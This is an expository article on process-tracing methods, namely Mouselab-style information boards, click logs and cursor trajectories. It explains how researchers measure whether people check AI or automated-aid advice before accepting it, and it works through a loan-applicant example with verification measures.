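# Process tracing in studies of AI advice: information boards, click logs and mouse tracking

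## What process tracing is and why studies of AI advice use it

Process tracing is a group of research methods that record the observable steps of a decision, such as the information a person opens, the buttons they click and the path of their cursor, to infer how they reached it. Psychologists took it up in the 1970s to study how people choose between options. Researchers use it to find out whether people check an AI system's recommendation before they accept or override it, as earlier researchers did with cockpit alarms and other automated aids.

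The final choice doesn't show whether a person checked an AI's advice before following it. Suppose that two operators, Ruth and Tom, each supervise the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. An alarm comes on, and an automated aid reports a leaking oxygen valve, but the valve is actually blocked. Ruth opens the tank level and the flow meter, sees readings that don't fit a leak, decides that the aid is probably more reliable than her own judgment, and orders the repair for a leak. Tom orders the same repair without opening anything. The two repair orders are identical, but a log of what each operator opened would let a researcher see that Ruth looked at the readings and Tom did not.

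Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, ran experiments on a simulation of this kind. Operators must click on a tank, a flow meter or a history graph to see its readings, which stay visible for ten seconds. For most faults, two to four readings are enough to confirm or refute the aid's diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues treat Ruth's error and Tom's as different failures. Ruth's is a decision bias in the strict sense, because she had the contrary evidence and gave it too little weight. Tom's is closer to complacency, the habit of not monitoring a machine that usually works. The difference matters for preventing such errors, because a reminder to look at the flow meter might help Tom but not Ruth, who has already looked at it.

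### The basic terms

Verification means consulting information, other than the advice itself, that can show whether the advice is right. Rereading the recommendation does not count. Ruth verified and Tom did not. The term refers only to what a person consults, not to what they conclude from it, so a person can verify and still get the answer wrong.

Overreliance means accepting advice that is wrong. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use the word this way in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* and distinguish it from trust. Researchers can observe reliance because it is an action, but they usually have to ask people about trust, which is an attitude. By this definition, Ruth and Tom overrelied to the same degree.

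Research on automation has two older terms for errors people make with automated aids. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on several years of experiments, defines an omission error as failing to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it, and a commission error as following an aid's wrong directive or warning, either without checking it or despite contrary indications. In one of Skitka's experiments, students made both kinds of error while flying a simulated aircraft with a monitoring aid. The aid stayed silent on six of 100 events and issued a wrong directive on six others, so there were six chances to make each kind of error. Commission errors are cases of overreliance. A count of how often people agree with the aid misses omission errors, because they involve no recommendation to accept or reject.

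Researchers use "automation bias" in two ways. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, a study of airline-type cockpits, apply it to omission and commission errors that result from using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, apply much the same definition to hiring algorithms. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, use the term more broadly to mean any tendency to over-rely on an automated system. Showing bias in this broad sense requires only evidence that people follow the system too often. The narrow definition makes a claim about process, that the cue replaced a search for information, and counting errors cannot establish this, so researchers have to observe the search.

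### What agreement rates and shifts of opinion leave out

Most studies of AI advice measure outcomes. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the person's final answer matches the recommendation. When the answer is a number, researchers often ask for an estimate before the advice and another after it, then divide the change by the distance between the first estimate and the advice. Someone who first says 100, sees advice of 160 and settles on 130 has moved halfway. Other studies count corrections. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach showed participants job applicants with scores that seemed to come from an algorithm, let them edit the scores, and took fewer edits as a sign of greater reliance.

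All three measures record the outcome but not how the participant reached it. An unedited score may come from a participant who read the application and found the score fair, or from one who never read it. The person who moved from 100 to 130 may have looked up two sources that pointed to something in between, or may have split the difference because it felt safe. Liu and colleagues put the objection in terms of motive, arguing that outcome measures cannot separate "active rational reliance" from "passive blind compliance".

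If researchers plant errors in the advice, they can measure overreliance by how often participants agree with the wrong recommendations, without agreement with the correct ones inflating the measure. But Ruth and Tom still get the same score. The method also provides evidence only from trials where the advice is wrong, and these have to be rare if the aid is to seem believable. In Skitka's flight task, the aid's directives were right 94 per cent of the time, so a participant who followed every directive without checking it would have looked like a good user of the aid on nearly every trial. A log of verification provides evidence from all the trials, including those where accepting the advice unchecked did no harm.

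Accepting an aid's advice without checking it may be a sensible policy if the aid is right 94 times in 100, checking is slow and a mistake does little harm. A log can show that Tom did not look, but whether he should have depends on the aid's reliability, the time and effort looking takes and the harm an error would do, none of which is in the log.

### From envelopes to the browser

Decision researchers faced the same problem long before anyone studied AI advice. They wanted to know what rules people use to choose between options, and they usually inferred those rules from the options and the choices people made. Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder (2021) recount in *Automatic Discovery and Description of Human Planning Strategies* that models of this sort sometimes contradicted one another but fitted the same data equally well. According to Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) in *Adaptive Strategy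 Selection in Decision Making*, many researchers believed that people switch to simpler rules under time pressure, but almost all of the evidence came from analyses of inputs and outputs, which are generally not adequate to demonstrate a switch.

In their task, a participant chooses between four gambles, each with four possible payoffs. The probabilities of the four outcomes are the same for every gamble, so the display has 20 cells, four for probabilities and sixteen for payoffs. A participant who follows the weighted additive rule multiplies each payoff by its probability, adds up the products for each gamble and takes the highest total, which requires all 20 cells. Under the lexicographic rule, the participant finds the most probable outcome and takes the gamble that pays most if it occurs. This requires only eight cells, the four probabilities and the four payoffs for that outcome. The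 two rules often lead to the same choice. In simulations by Payne and colleagues, the lexicographic rule reached about 90 per cent of the accuracy of the full calculation when the probabilities differed widely. A good choice is therefore poor evidence of a thorough search, but the pattern of opened cells distinguishes the two rules.

To see that pattern, the researcher has to keep the cells closed until the participant asks for them. A display that does this is called an information board. Its cells are usually arranged as options by attributes, and revealing a cell is called an opening. *Appendix*, the technical chapter of Payne, Bettman and Johnson's (1993) book on adaptive decision making, describes the board that Payne used in 1976, a sheet of cardboard with envelopes attached in rows and columns. The participant pulled a card from an envelope, turned it round, read it and put it back.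 Researchers also used the method with professionals. *The Effects of Task Size and Similarity on the Decision Behavior of Bank Loan Officers* combined information boards with thinking aloud, the other main process-tracing method of the period, in which participants say what they are considering as they work.

Looking up information on a cardboard board was slow and laborious. In the 1980s Payne, Bettman and Johnson moved the board onto an IBM personal computer with a mouse-operated program called Mouselab. A box on the screen opened when the cursor entered it and closed when the cursor left, so only one box could be open at a time. The program recorded the order in which participants opened the boxes and how long each box stayed open. Payne and colleagues calculated that a participant could move between boxes in less than a tenth of a second, and argued that the pace of search therefore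 depended mainly on how long participants took to decide where to point.

MouselabWEB, the browser version, works on the same principle. Its introductory page, *Monitoring information acquisition processes on the Web*, describes boxes that open while the pointer rests on them and a program that records when each box opens and closes. MouselabWEB runs in an ordinary web page, so participants can take part from home without installing anything. It was first used in experiments in the summer of 2004, according to the project's *Research Applications* page.

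Research on automated aids approached the subject differently. Mosier and colleagues had pilots fly scenarios with built-in opportunities for omission and commission errors. Their definition of automation bias already depended on whether people seek information, but counting errors did not fully answer that question. In Skitka's flight task, the gauges were in plain view in one corner of the screen throughout. Participants made an average of 3.92 commission errors out of a possible six, but their button presses could not show who had glanced at the gauges first. Skitka tried to solve this problem with written scenarios that made the automated and the other information equally prominent, so that anyone who still followed the automation was more likely to be discounting the other evidence than overlooking it. The life-support simulation offered a more direct solution, because its readings open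 only on a click and a program can count the clicks. Manzey and colleagues report that in two earlier studies with this kind of task, people who followed a wrong diagnosis had mostly not verified it properly.

### Three kinds of record

Studies of AI advice now track which items people open on an information board, what they click and which pages they visit in a working interface, and how they move the cursor. These measures differ in how much the researcher observes and how much the researcher must infer.

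An information board's log records which cells the participant opened, in what order, and when each opening began and ended. It also shows which cells stayed closed, which may be its most useful part. If the one reading that would have exposed the error stayed closed, the participant did not see it on that trial. An open cell shows only that the information was available, and concluding that the participant read, understood and used it requires a further assumption. Manzey and colleagues found signs of a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which people call up contradictory information but process it inattentively. Ruth saw the evidence and discounted it, but someone who never took it in could produce the same log. Researchers also have to infer the participant's strategy. Skirzyński and colleagues describe a version of Mouselab for studying planning, in which participants pay a small fee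 for each click. To identify the strategies used in that task, Jain and other researchers read through the clicks by hand and built a set of 79 strategies that reproduced them.

Studies that log clicks and page visits use interfaces that resemble the ones people work with, where much of the information is already in view. Liu and colleagues gave 77 participants a split screen, with the task on the left and a chatbot and search page on the right. Browser extensions logged clicks, scrolling, mouse movement, key presses, copying, pasting, highlighting, deletions, switches to another window and idle spells of three seconds or more. It is certain that these events happened, but often unclear what they mean. A three-second pause, for example, may be careful reading or a distraction. The absence of an event is also harder to interpret than on an information board, because people can verify a statement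 without leaving a trace. In this study, participants could judge the chatbot's quiz statements from common sense, without clicking. Checking a summary against its article may produce only some scrolling. Checking a travel plan against outside sources usually involves a search or a change of window, which the log does record. Martijn Willemsen, one of the makers of MouselabWEB, argues that simple clickstreams give too little insight into the user's thinking, and that hovering and eye movements give more. His talk is included in the seminar report by Bauer, Carterette and colleagues (2023), *Frontiers of Information Access Experimentation for Research and Education*.

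A cursor trajectory is the time-stamped path of the mouse pointer from the start of a response to the button the person chooses. The participant usually starts at the bottom of the screen and moves to one of two buttons in the upper corners, such as "accept" and "reject", while the computer records the pointer's position many times a second. The researcher observes only these positions and times. If the path bows towards "reject" before ending at "accept", researchers usually infer that "reject" was still competing with "accept" while the hand was moving. This inference is tenuous, since a late change of mind, an awkward grip or a slow start can also bend the path. The trajectory alone also can't show whether the person verified the advice, because it covers only the act of answering, and a person can move the cursor hesitantly or in a straight line without having consulted any evidence.

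## How an information board works when one item is AI advice

Suppose that a bank can lend to only one of two applicants, A and B, and that Nadia, a participant in an experiment, has to choose between them. Four facts about each applicant are available: income, debts, payment history and employment. They sit in a grid of eight closed cells, with a column for each applicant and a row for each attribute. A line above the grid reads "The AI recommends A". The instructions tell Nadia to pick the applicant with the stronger finances, but never one who has defaulted on a loan in the past two years. The cells contain the following:

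| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income | £52,000 | £41,000 |
| Debts | £3,000 | £9,000 |
| Payment history | Defaulted on a loan last year | No missed payments |
| Employment | Six years in the same job | Two years in the same job |

A is ahead on income, debts and employment, so an AI that overlooked the default would recommend A. But the default rules A out, so the right answer is B. A's payment history is the diagnostic item, the only one of the eight cells that would show Nadia that the AI was wrong.

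### One trial from start to finish

The trial starts when the grid appears. Nadia can read the row and column labels, so she knows that each applicant has a payment history, but not what is in it. She moves the pointer onto the cell for A's income, which opens and shows £52,000. When she moves the pointer away, the cell closes and the program adds a line to the log. She does the same with B's income and then with both applicants' debts. Only one cell can be open at a time, so she has to remember A's debts while she looks at B's. Then she clicks the button for A, and the trial ends.

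In the days of cardboard and envelopes, as Yıldırım and Taşabat recount in *Dynamic MouselabWEB* (2019), the researcher wrote down the sequence of openings by hand. A browser can do it automatically, because it registers one event when the pointer enters a box and another when it leaves. Nadia's trial would produce a log like this, with times in seconds from the appearance of the grid:

| Participant | Trial | Item | Start | End | Advice state | Advice correctness | Response |
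| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 7 | A, income | 1.4 | 2.3 | visible | wrong | |
| 12 | 7 | B, income | 2.7 | 3.4 | visible | wrong | |
| 12 | 7 | A, debts | 3.9 | 4.6 | visible | wrong | |
| 12 | 7 | B, debts | 5.0 | 5.6 | visible | wrong | |
| 12 | 7 | Choice | 7.8 | 7.8 | visible | wrong | A |

The item field should name the cell's content, because its position may differ between participants. The advice state field records whether the recommendation was on the screen during the opening. The advice correctness field comes from the researcher's answer key, which Nadia never sees. Without this field, the researcher could not use the log to tell overreliance from sensible agreement. A general tool such as MouselabWEB logs the openings, but researchers studying advice have to add the two advice fields.

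The log has no rows for cells that stay closed, so the researcher finds them by comparing the log with a list of everything on the board. Here, Nadia left four cells unopened, including A's payment history, so she accepted wrong advice without seeing the one fact against it.

### Why the diagnostic item must sit outside the advice

Many AI tools give reasons along with a recommendation. If the line above the grid read "The AI recommends A: high income, low debts, one default last year", Nadia would see the evidence against the advice as she read it. She could catch the error without opening any cells, and the log would look the same as if she had ignored the evidence. The board can record verification only if the diagnostic item has its own cell.

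The other cells must not reveal the error either. If A's debts read "£3,000, in default since last year", opening the debts cell would also count as a check. An unopened cell is evidence of ignorance only if people can't work out its content from the rest of the screen. In *Applying the decision moving window to risky choice*, Franco-Watkins and Johnson (2011) used gambles with two possible payoffs each, so anyone who had seen that one payoff had a 30 per cent chance knew that the other had a 70 per cent chance.

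If the AI falsely writes that A has a clean payment history, Nadia may feel that she has already checked and leave the payment history cell closed. This effect is worth studying, but the researcher needs to be able to detect it. One solution is to put the explanation behind a button and log it as a separate item, so that reading the AI's reasons doesn't count as verification.

### Hover or click, free or paid

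Hovering is quick and takes little effort, which brings it closer to ordinary looking. It also opens cells by accident, because a pointer on its way to the bottom row crosses the rows above. In *Out of sight*, a study of how wording affects risky choices, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Kühberger (2014) set MouselabWEB to open a cell only after the pointer had been over it for 20 milliseconds. This delay removes the fastest crossings but still lets through openings too short to read. They also gave participants an unrelated practice task, so that their first clumsy attempts with the boxes stayed out of the data.

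A click is a clearer sign than hovering that the person wanted the information, but it is harder to decide when a clicked cell should close. If it closes on a timer, as the gauges do after ten seconds in the life-support simulation of Manzey and colleagues, the person may have looked away long before. With hovering, the cell at least closes when the person moves the pointer away, although the pointer can rest in a cell while the person looks elsewhere. Papers should state which version they used, because descriptions vary. Payne and colleagues' original Mouselab opened boxes on hover, but Skirzyński and colleagues describe it as a display that people click.

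Opening an item usually takes only time and effort, but Mouselab-MDP, the planning version of Mouselab, also charges a fee for each click. As Skirzyński and colleagues describe it, a network of circles replaces the grid, and each circle hides a reward or a punishment. The participant picks a route from the start to the far edge and scores the sum of the rewards along it minus the click fees. Because researchers know the fee for each click, they can calculate how much searching would have been worthwhile.

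The same calculation works for the loan task. Suppose that Nadia earns £1 for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, that the AI is right nine times in ten, and that its errors always show up in the payment history of the applicant it recommends. If she accepts the advice unchecked, she earns 90p on average. If she opens that one cell first, she always gets the right answer and earns £1 minus the fee. She therefore earns more by checking if the fee is below 10p, and more by accepting the advice unchecked if it is above. On a free board, checking takes only time and effort, which the researcher can't easily convert into pence, so it is much harder to tell whether Nadia checked too little. A paid board is good for testing whether people check when it is worth the fee, but fees discourage looking, so it is a poor guide to how often they would check for free.

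### Where the cells go

People often start at the top left and tend to stop before they reach the end. If payment history is always in the bottom row, some participants will miss it because of its position. The usual remedy is to vary the order of the rows and columns between participants. MouselabWEB has this built in, and the camera example in its demonstration experiment comes in eight orders, which the experimenter assigns by condition number.

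Shuffling the rows on every trial goes further, but participants then have to search for each label again, which adds time and effort. Keeping one order for each participant seems the better compromise. The applicant whom the AI recommends should also vary, as should the attribute that reveals its mistakes. If every error showed up in the payment history, participants who noticed this would soon open only that cell. That would be a very efficient way to check the advice, but not much like how people check an AI whose mistakes they can't predict.

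### When the advice appears

Advice onset is the moment the recommendation becomes visible. In Nadia's trial, as in many real tools, the recommendation appears at the same time as the grid. Her whole search then takes place under the influence of the advice, and the researcher can't tell from her log what she would have opened without it. The researcher needs a comparison group that sees the same applicants but no advice in order to estimate search truncation, which means ending the search earlier than one would have without advice.

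If the advice appeared midway, say 3.6 seconds into the trial, Nadia's log would record the advice state as "hidden" for the first two openings and "visible" for the next two. A drop in one person's new openings after the advice appears doesn't by itself show that the advice caused it, because people open fewer new cells late in a trial anyway, when fewer are left. A comparison group without advice would show how steep the drop normally is.

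Many experiments ask for a first answer, then show the advice and ask for a final one. In this design, the board records a complete unaided search before the advice arrives. If Nadia opened A's payment history before her first answer, she can remember it and know that the AI is wrong, so not reopening the history after the advice isn't a failure to verify. The researcher has to count what she saw in both phases. Giving a first answer may also make her more inclined to defend it, and people rarely have to write one down before they consult an AI at work.

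When the AI gives advice only on request, the recommendation becomes a ninth closed cell. The log then shows whether Nadia asked for the advice, and whether she did so before or after looking at the facts. However, people who ask are probably unsure or trust the AI more, so if they check less than the others, the advice may not be the reason.

### Whether closed cells change the search

On an ordinary paper form, Nadia might notice A's default without looking for it. On a board, she has to decide to look for it, move the mouse and remember what she read after the cell closes. Critics of information boards argue that this extra work changes the search that the board is supposed to record.

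In *Multiple-Reason Decision Making Based on Automatic Processing* (2008), Glöckner and Betsch suspected that Mouselab itself caused the finding that people switch to simpler rules under time pressure, because they can't weigh information they haven't had time to uncover. Glöckner and Betsch showed all the information openly in one experiment and used standard Mouselab with different time limits in another. They concluded that people can apply the full weighted additive rule extremely quickly if the procedure doesn't restrict their search. If that carries over to AI advice, some participants who seem to rely on the AI may simply lack the time to open cells.

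Franco-Watkins and Johnson measured the effect of the closed cells more directly. They gave 78 students 40 choices between two gambles, with eight cells of information per choice, the same number as in the loan example. A third of the students saw all the cells open while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Another third had to look at a cell to unmask it, and the rest had to put the cursor on it.

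| | Open display | Cells opened by gaze | Cells opened by cursor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looks or openings per choice | 18.3 | 13.0 | 16.0 |
| Average length of each, in milliseconds | 271 | 475 | 574 |
| Share of the eight cells seen | 91% | 99% | almost 100% |
| Share that were returns to a cell already seen | 49% | 31% | 38% |

The students who used the cursor also took longest to decide, while the two eye-tracked groups took about equally long, so the delay seems to come more from the mouse than from the masks. People with closed cells looked at as much of the information as people with an open display, if anything more, at least on a small board with no advice and no reported time limit. Eye tracking on the open display probably undercounts what people see, though, because they can pick up a number from the corner of the eye. People who had to uncover the cells looked longer at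 each one and returned to it less often. This matters for studies of AI advice because a natural way to check a recommendation is to look again at a fact that doesn't fit it. Comparing their results with an earlier experiment on a different task, Franco-Watkins and Johnson suggest that the mouse version may discourage low-effort double-checking, but they call for further tests.

The type of display made no significant difference to choices overall, but for two of the five kinds of gamble, students who opened cells by gaze took the riskier option more often than those who used the cursor (59 per cent against 39 for one kind, and 37 against 21 for the other). Franco-Watkins and Johnson had not expected this and declined to speculate about it. With 26 people in each group, it could easily be chance.

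A board can also prompt people to think of things they would otherwise have overlooked. Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Kühberger asked people to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble, worded as lives saved or as lives lost. On a board with six cells, 59 per cent chose the certain option under the first wording and 39 per cent under the second, the usual effect of wording. On another board, they added two empty cells where the description of the certain option was incomplete. The effect disappeared, with 41 per cent choosing the certain option under either wording. Different participants used each board, so the comparison is not conclusive, but the added cells contained no information. In the loan task, a closed cell labelled "Payment history" reminds Nadia to check it. An officer with a forty-page file may not think of it, so a board can make people check more than they otherwise would,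 as well as less.

### Whether comparisons between conditions escape the problem

Defenders of the method can reply that most experiments compare conditions. If people open six cells without advice and four with it, and every opening takes the same effort in both conditions, the effort can't explain the difference. The gamble experiment provides some support for this, since people moved between cells in a very similar order across the three displays, although how long they looked was not as similar.

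The reply works only if the effort of opening a cell has the same effect in both conditions, and advice can change that effect even when the effort itself is constant. Suppose that glancing at an open form takes 1p worth of effort for Nadia and opening a closed cell takes 5p worth. Knowing A's payment history is worth 20p to her without advice, but only 3p with advice from an AI she trusts, because she already expects A to be the right answer. She therefore looks at the history on the open form with or without advice, but on the board she looks only when there is no advice. A researcher using the board would conclude that advice stops people from checking, although it wouldn't stop Nadia on the open form. If opening a cell took 25p worth of effort, she wouldn't look in either condition, and the researcher would conclude that advice makes no difference.

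The risk is greatest when the advice is visible from the start and participants have to open everything else, because the board then makes the AI the easiest source to consult. A time limit increases the risk, because participants with advice spend time reading it that the group without advice can spend opening cells.

Researchers can test for this by varying how quickly the cells open as well as the advice. In each advice condition, half of the participants might get cells that open at once and the other half cells that open after a one-second delay. If advice reduces checking by about the same amount at both speeds, the closed cells are probably not producing the effect. If the reduction is much larger with the delay, the result applies only to settings where looking things up is about that slow.

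### Layered screens that do the same job

No published experiment seems to put AI advice into a standard Mouselab matrix of options by attributes. The closest is probably *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids* (Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues, 2022). In one of its tasks, participants chose the most affordable of several mortgages and clicked on boxes to see the interest rates for different periods. An algorithm had worked out an efficient way to search, and participants received it as step-by-step instructions in plain English, which improved their performance. But the advice covered only how to search, not which mortgage to choose. Opening a box is a way of following such advice, so the clicks measure compliance and can't also serve as evidence of verification.

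In a talk included in the report by Bauer and colleagues, Martijn Willemsen describes a study with actual recommendations. An algorithm suggested films, and people saw only the titles until they hovered over one to see its poster and further details. The hovers showed how many suggestions people inspected. A list of 20 films took more effort than a list of five, which made the choice harder and left people less satisfied. Because no film is a wrong answer, a study like this can measure how much people look into recommendations but not whether they catch bad ones.

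Researchers can use layered dashboards and reference viewers. A layered dashboard shows the recommendation on the first screen and keeps the underlying data behind tabs or buttons, much as the life-support simulation does with its gauges. A reference viewer opens documents, such as the safety information for a drug, in a panel beside the task. Both can log the same fields as the loan board and keep the diagnostic item separate from the advice. Having to click to see the details is also less artificial, because people who use such software at work do so anyway.

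They record what the person saw less precisely, because a single opening may reveal a whole page. Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Kühberger had this problem with a board that had just two cells, one for each option. People kept the cell with the gamble open for 24.9 seconds and the one with the certain outcome open for 9.5, most likely because the gamble took twelve words and numbers to describe and the certain outcome took three. A long dwell time (how long an item stays open) may therefore mean only that there was a lot to read. If A's default were in the ninth line of a credit report, the log would show that Nadia opened the report but not whether she read as far as that line. Giving the diagnostic fact its own page solves this but makes the credit report less realistic.

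## Turning a log of openings into measures of verification effort

Researchers have to reduce a log to a few numbers to compare people or conditions, and different numbers can lead to opposite conclusions about the same search. Suppose that Priya, another participant in the loan experiment, faces applicants A and B in two parallel versions of one trial. She gets no advice in the first, and in the second the line "The AI recommends A" appears above the grid. In both versions, the diagnostic item is A's payment history, which contains the default.

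Without advice, Priya opens A's income, debts and payment history, then B's payment history, debts and income, then A's income again and A's employment. The cells are open for 12 of the trial's 20 seconds. With advice, she opens A's income, A's debts and B's debts for a total of 3 seconds and chooses A after 5 seconds. No real experiment could observe both searches, because Priya would remember the first, but comparing them shows how each measure works.

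### The measures and a worked example

In the table, a transition is a move from one opening to the next. It is within-option if both cells belong to the same applicant, and within-attribute if both show the same attribute.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers | Without advice | With advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any access | 1 if the person opened at least one item, otherwise 0 | Did they look at any evidence? | 1 | 1 |
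| Diagnostic access | 1 if the person opened the diagnostic item, otherwise 0 | Did they open the item that would reveal the error? | 1 | 0 |
| Coverage | Different items opened ÷ items available | How much of the evidence did they open? | 7/8 | 3/8 |
| Number of openings | Count of all openings | How many times did they look something up? | 8 | 3 |
| Reopenings | Openings − different items opened | How often did they go back? | 1 | 0 |
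| Dwell time | Closing time − opening time, summed over openings | How long was the evidence on the screen? | 12 s | 3 s |
| View-time percentage | 100 × total dwell time ÷ total task time | What part of their time went on viewing evidence? | 60% | 60% |
| Share on the recommended option | Openings of A's cells ÷ all openings | Did they look mainly at the option the AI favours? | 5/8 (63%) | 2/3 (67%) |
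| Search-pattern index | (Within-option − within-attribute transitions) ÷ (within-option + within-attribute transitions) | Did they study one option at a time or compare options attribute by attribute? | (5 − 2)/7 = 0.43 | (1 − 1)/2 = 0 |

All of these measures leave out openings of the advice itself and of any explanation the AI gives.

View-time percentage is 60 in both versions, although Priya viewed the evidence for only a quarter as long with advice. The rest of the trial shortened by the same proportion, from 8 seconds to 2, so the percentage didn't change. The measure suits tasks with a separate reference source, such as the drug handbook that participants could open in the simulated prescribing system of *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. It describes how people divide their time, so a paper that reports it should also give the viewing time in seconds.

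The share of openings on the recommended option barely changes either, and it is very unstable with only three openings. If Priya had opened B's income instead of A's, the share would have fallen from 67 per cent to 33. Researchers also need to calculate the share for the group without advice, using the applicant the AI would have recommended. Priya gave A most of her openings even when nobody had recommended A.

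The same comparison can use viewing time instead of openings. In *Political affiliation impacts climate attention and choice beyond extreme weather exposure* (Wyss, Guizar Rosales and colleagues, 2026), Americans chose between options that differed in a cash bonus and in real carbon emissions, with the figures hidden in MouselabWEB boxes. Each person's score was the time spent on the carbon figures minus the time spent on the bonus figures, divided by the sum of the two. It runs from −1, for someone who looked only at money, to +1, for someone who looked only at carbon. A study of advice could compare the recommended and rejected options in the same way. If a person opens nothing, this score, the share of openings and the search-pattern index all require dividing zero by zero. Entering 0 for these trials would be a mistake, because 0 on a scale from −1 to +1 means balanced attention.

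There is only weak evidence that openings and dwell time show how much weight a person gave to each fact. In *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice*, 40 students chose between pairs of gambles on a board with eight boxes. They opened the largest possible payoffs most often, but decision rules that put the largest payoffs first predicted their choices no better than chance. The number of openings depended partly on the problem, because students looked more often at payoffs that differed a lot between the two gambles. On Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Kühberger's six-cell board, the change of wording shifted choices but hardly changed where people looked. Outcomes, as opposed to probabilities, took 54 per cent of the openings under one wording and 50 per cent under the other. If Priya had opened A's payment history three times, she might have given it great weight or just been surprised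 by it.

### The search-pattern index and chance

Priya's index of 0.43 without advice is about what a person would score by opening cells at random, so it does not by itself show a tendency to study one applicant at a time. From any cell on the loan board, three of the other seven belong to the same applicant, one shows the same attribute for the other applicant, and three differ in both. The index excludes moves to these last three, which are diagonal on the grid. Random search therefore produces three within-option transitions for every within-attribute one, and an average index of (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5.

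Ettlin, Bröder and Henninger (2014) point out in *A new task format for investigating information search and organization* that random searches have an average index of zero only on boards with as many options as attributes. They simulated 100,000 random searches of a board with four of each. The average index was zero, but half of the searches scored −0.33 or lower, or 0.33 or higher, so even on a balanced board a moderate score from one trial means little.

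Two transitions are far too few to show how someone searches. If both count towards the index, its only possible values are −1, 0 and +1. On the loan board, a random searcher would get +1 in 56 per cent of such cases, 0 in 38 per cent and −1 in 6 per cent. Priya's fall from 0.43 to 0 is therefore no evidence that the advice changed how she searched. It shows only that she stopped early, which is clearer from the number of openings. Ettlin and colleagues set the index to 0 for a single opening, so if advice cuts many searches in a study to one or two openings, the average index will also move towards zero, even if people's search strategies have not changed.

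Böckenholt and Hynan proposed an alternative, the search measure or SM, which corrects for the shape of the board and the number of transitions. *Influence of the Manner of Information Presentation on Risky Choice* and the gamble study both use it. If a board has O options and K attributes, and a person makes N transitions, of which w are within-option and b within-attribute, the formula is:

SM = √N × [(O × K ÷ N) × (w − b) − (K − O)] ÷ √[O² × (K − 1) + K² × (O − 1)]

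The term K − O removes the advantage that within-option moves have on a board with more attributes than options. If each opening were equally likely to be any cell, including the one just closed, SM would average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so readers can treat it roughly like a z-score. For Priya's search without advice, O is 2, K is 4, N is 7 and w − b is 3, which gives an SM of 0.71. With advice, N is 2 and w − b is 0, which gives −0.53. Both values are well within the range expected from random opening. Her first search falls slightly on the within-option side of chance by SM but slightly on the other side by the simple index, because SM accounts for the diagonal moves that a random searcher would make and Priya didn't.

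The simple index works when people make enough openings and follow a clear strategy. Ettlin and colleagues told some participants to add up all the evidence for each option, and others to compare the options on the most important cue first. The median index was 0.67 in the first group and −0.84 in the second, with averages of about 11 and 9 openings per trial. The instructions spelled out or strongly suggested the order of search, so the result shows that the index can detect a strategy people are known to be using, which is easier than inferring an unknown strategy from the index.

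Layout may also affect how people search. Ettlin and colleagues cite research in which people compared options attribute by attribute more often when the attributes were in rows, as they are on the loan board, but the gamble study found no significant difference between horizontal and vertical layouts. Until this is settled, the advice and no-advice groups should at least see the same mix of layouts.

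Neither end of the scale is better for verification. *The Relationship Between Cognitive Abilities and the Decision-Making Process* suggests that option-wise search may be more systematic and attribute-wise search quicker. But someone who reads A's income, debts and employment and then stops has searched option-wise and missed the default. Comparing the two payment histories, which is an attribute-wise search, would have revealed it.

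### Looking a lot and looking in the right place

Suppose that Omar opens every cell except A's payment history and accepts the AI's wrong advice. Lena opens only A's payment history, sees the default and chooses B. Omar's coverage is 7/8 and Lena's is 1/8, and he probably spends several times as long viewing evidence. He scores higher on any measure of total effort, even though only Lena opened the cell that could have revealed the error.

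A fall in effort can therefore be harmless, or even a benefit of the aid. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, participants gathered information step by step to pick out a hostile ship. With an automated aid, they took 15.85 steps on average, compared with 20.01 without it, and were more accurate. Among people who had the aid, taking more steps still correlated with higher accuracy (0.37), so the extra searching had some value, but the aid more than made up for the steps people skipped. A researcher who saw only the step counts might have reported a failure to verify.

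Total effort is still worth measuring because diagnostic access is defined only when the advice is wrong. When the advice is right, no cell reveals an error, so the researcher can only measure how much of the evidence people opened. People also can't know in advance where an error will be, unless the task tells them. If Lena always opens only the payment history, she will miss an AI error that shows up in the debts.

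Comparing the two measures can show whether people choose well which items to check. If Priya chose three of the eight cells at random, she would have a three in eight chance of including the diagnostic item. Across many trials, random choice would make the rate of diagnostic access equal to average coverage. If a group's average coverage on wrong-advice trials is 38 per cent but its members open the diagnostic item on 70 per cent of those trials, they are checking few items but choosing them well. A rate of 20 per cent with the same coverage would suggest that the advice, or the layout, is leading them away from the diagnostic item.

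### Cleaning the log

Accidental openings distort several measures. Suppose that Priya moves the pointer from A's income to B's debts and crosses B's income for 80 milliseconds. The raw log then contains an extra opening, plus a within-attribute and a within-option transition that she didn't intend. If she never opens B's income on purpose, her coverage is also too high by one cell. If the researcher deletes the accidental opening, one diagonal move remains, which the search-pattern index ignores. The researcher therefore has to delete accidental openings before calculating any measure. Deleting them can leave two openings of the same cell next to each other, and the researcher should decide in advance whether to merge these or count a reopening.

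There is no agreed minimum duration for an opening. Wyss and colleagues dropped openings shorter than 200 milliseconds, reasoning that people are unlikely to process such brief views consciously, and they describe this as standard practice in MouselabWEB studies. Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Kühberger's 20-millisecond delay instead prevented some boxes from opening at all. MouselabWEB's analysis page, *Datalyser*, deletes openings shorter than a threshold the researcher chooses, then calculates how long and how often each box was opened.

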